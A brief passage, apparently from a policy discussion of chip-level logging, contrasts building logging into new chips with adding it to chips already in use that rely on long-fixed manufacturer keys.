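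Nobody has made logging chips yet, so their designers can build in the new standards from the start. The risk is greater for proposals to add logging to chips already in use. Their main advantage is speed, but they rely on keys that manufacturers fixed in the hardware years ago.
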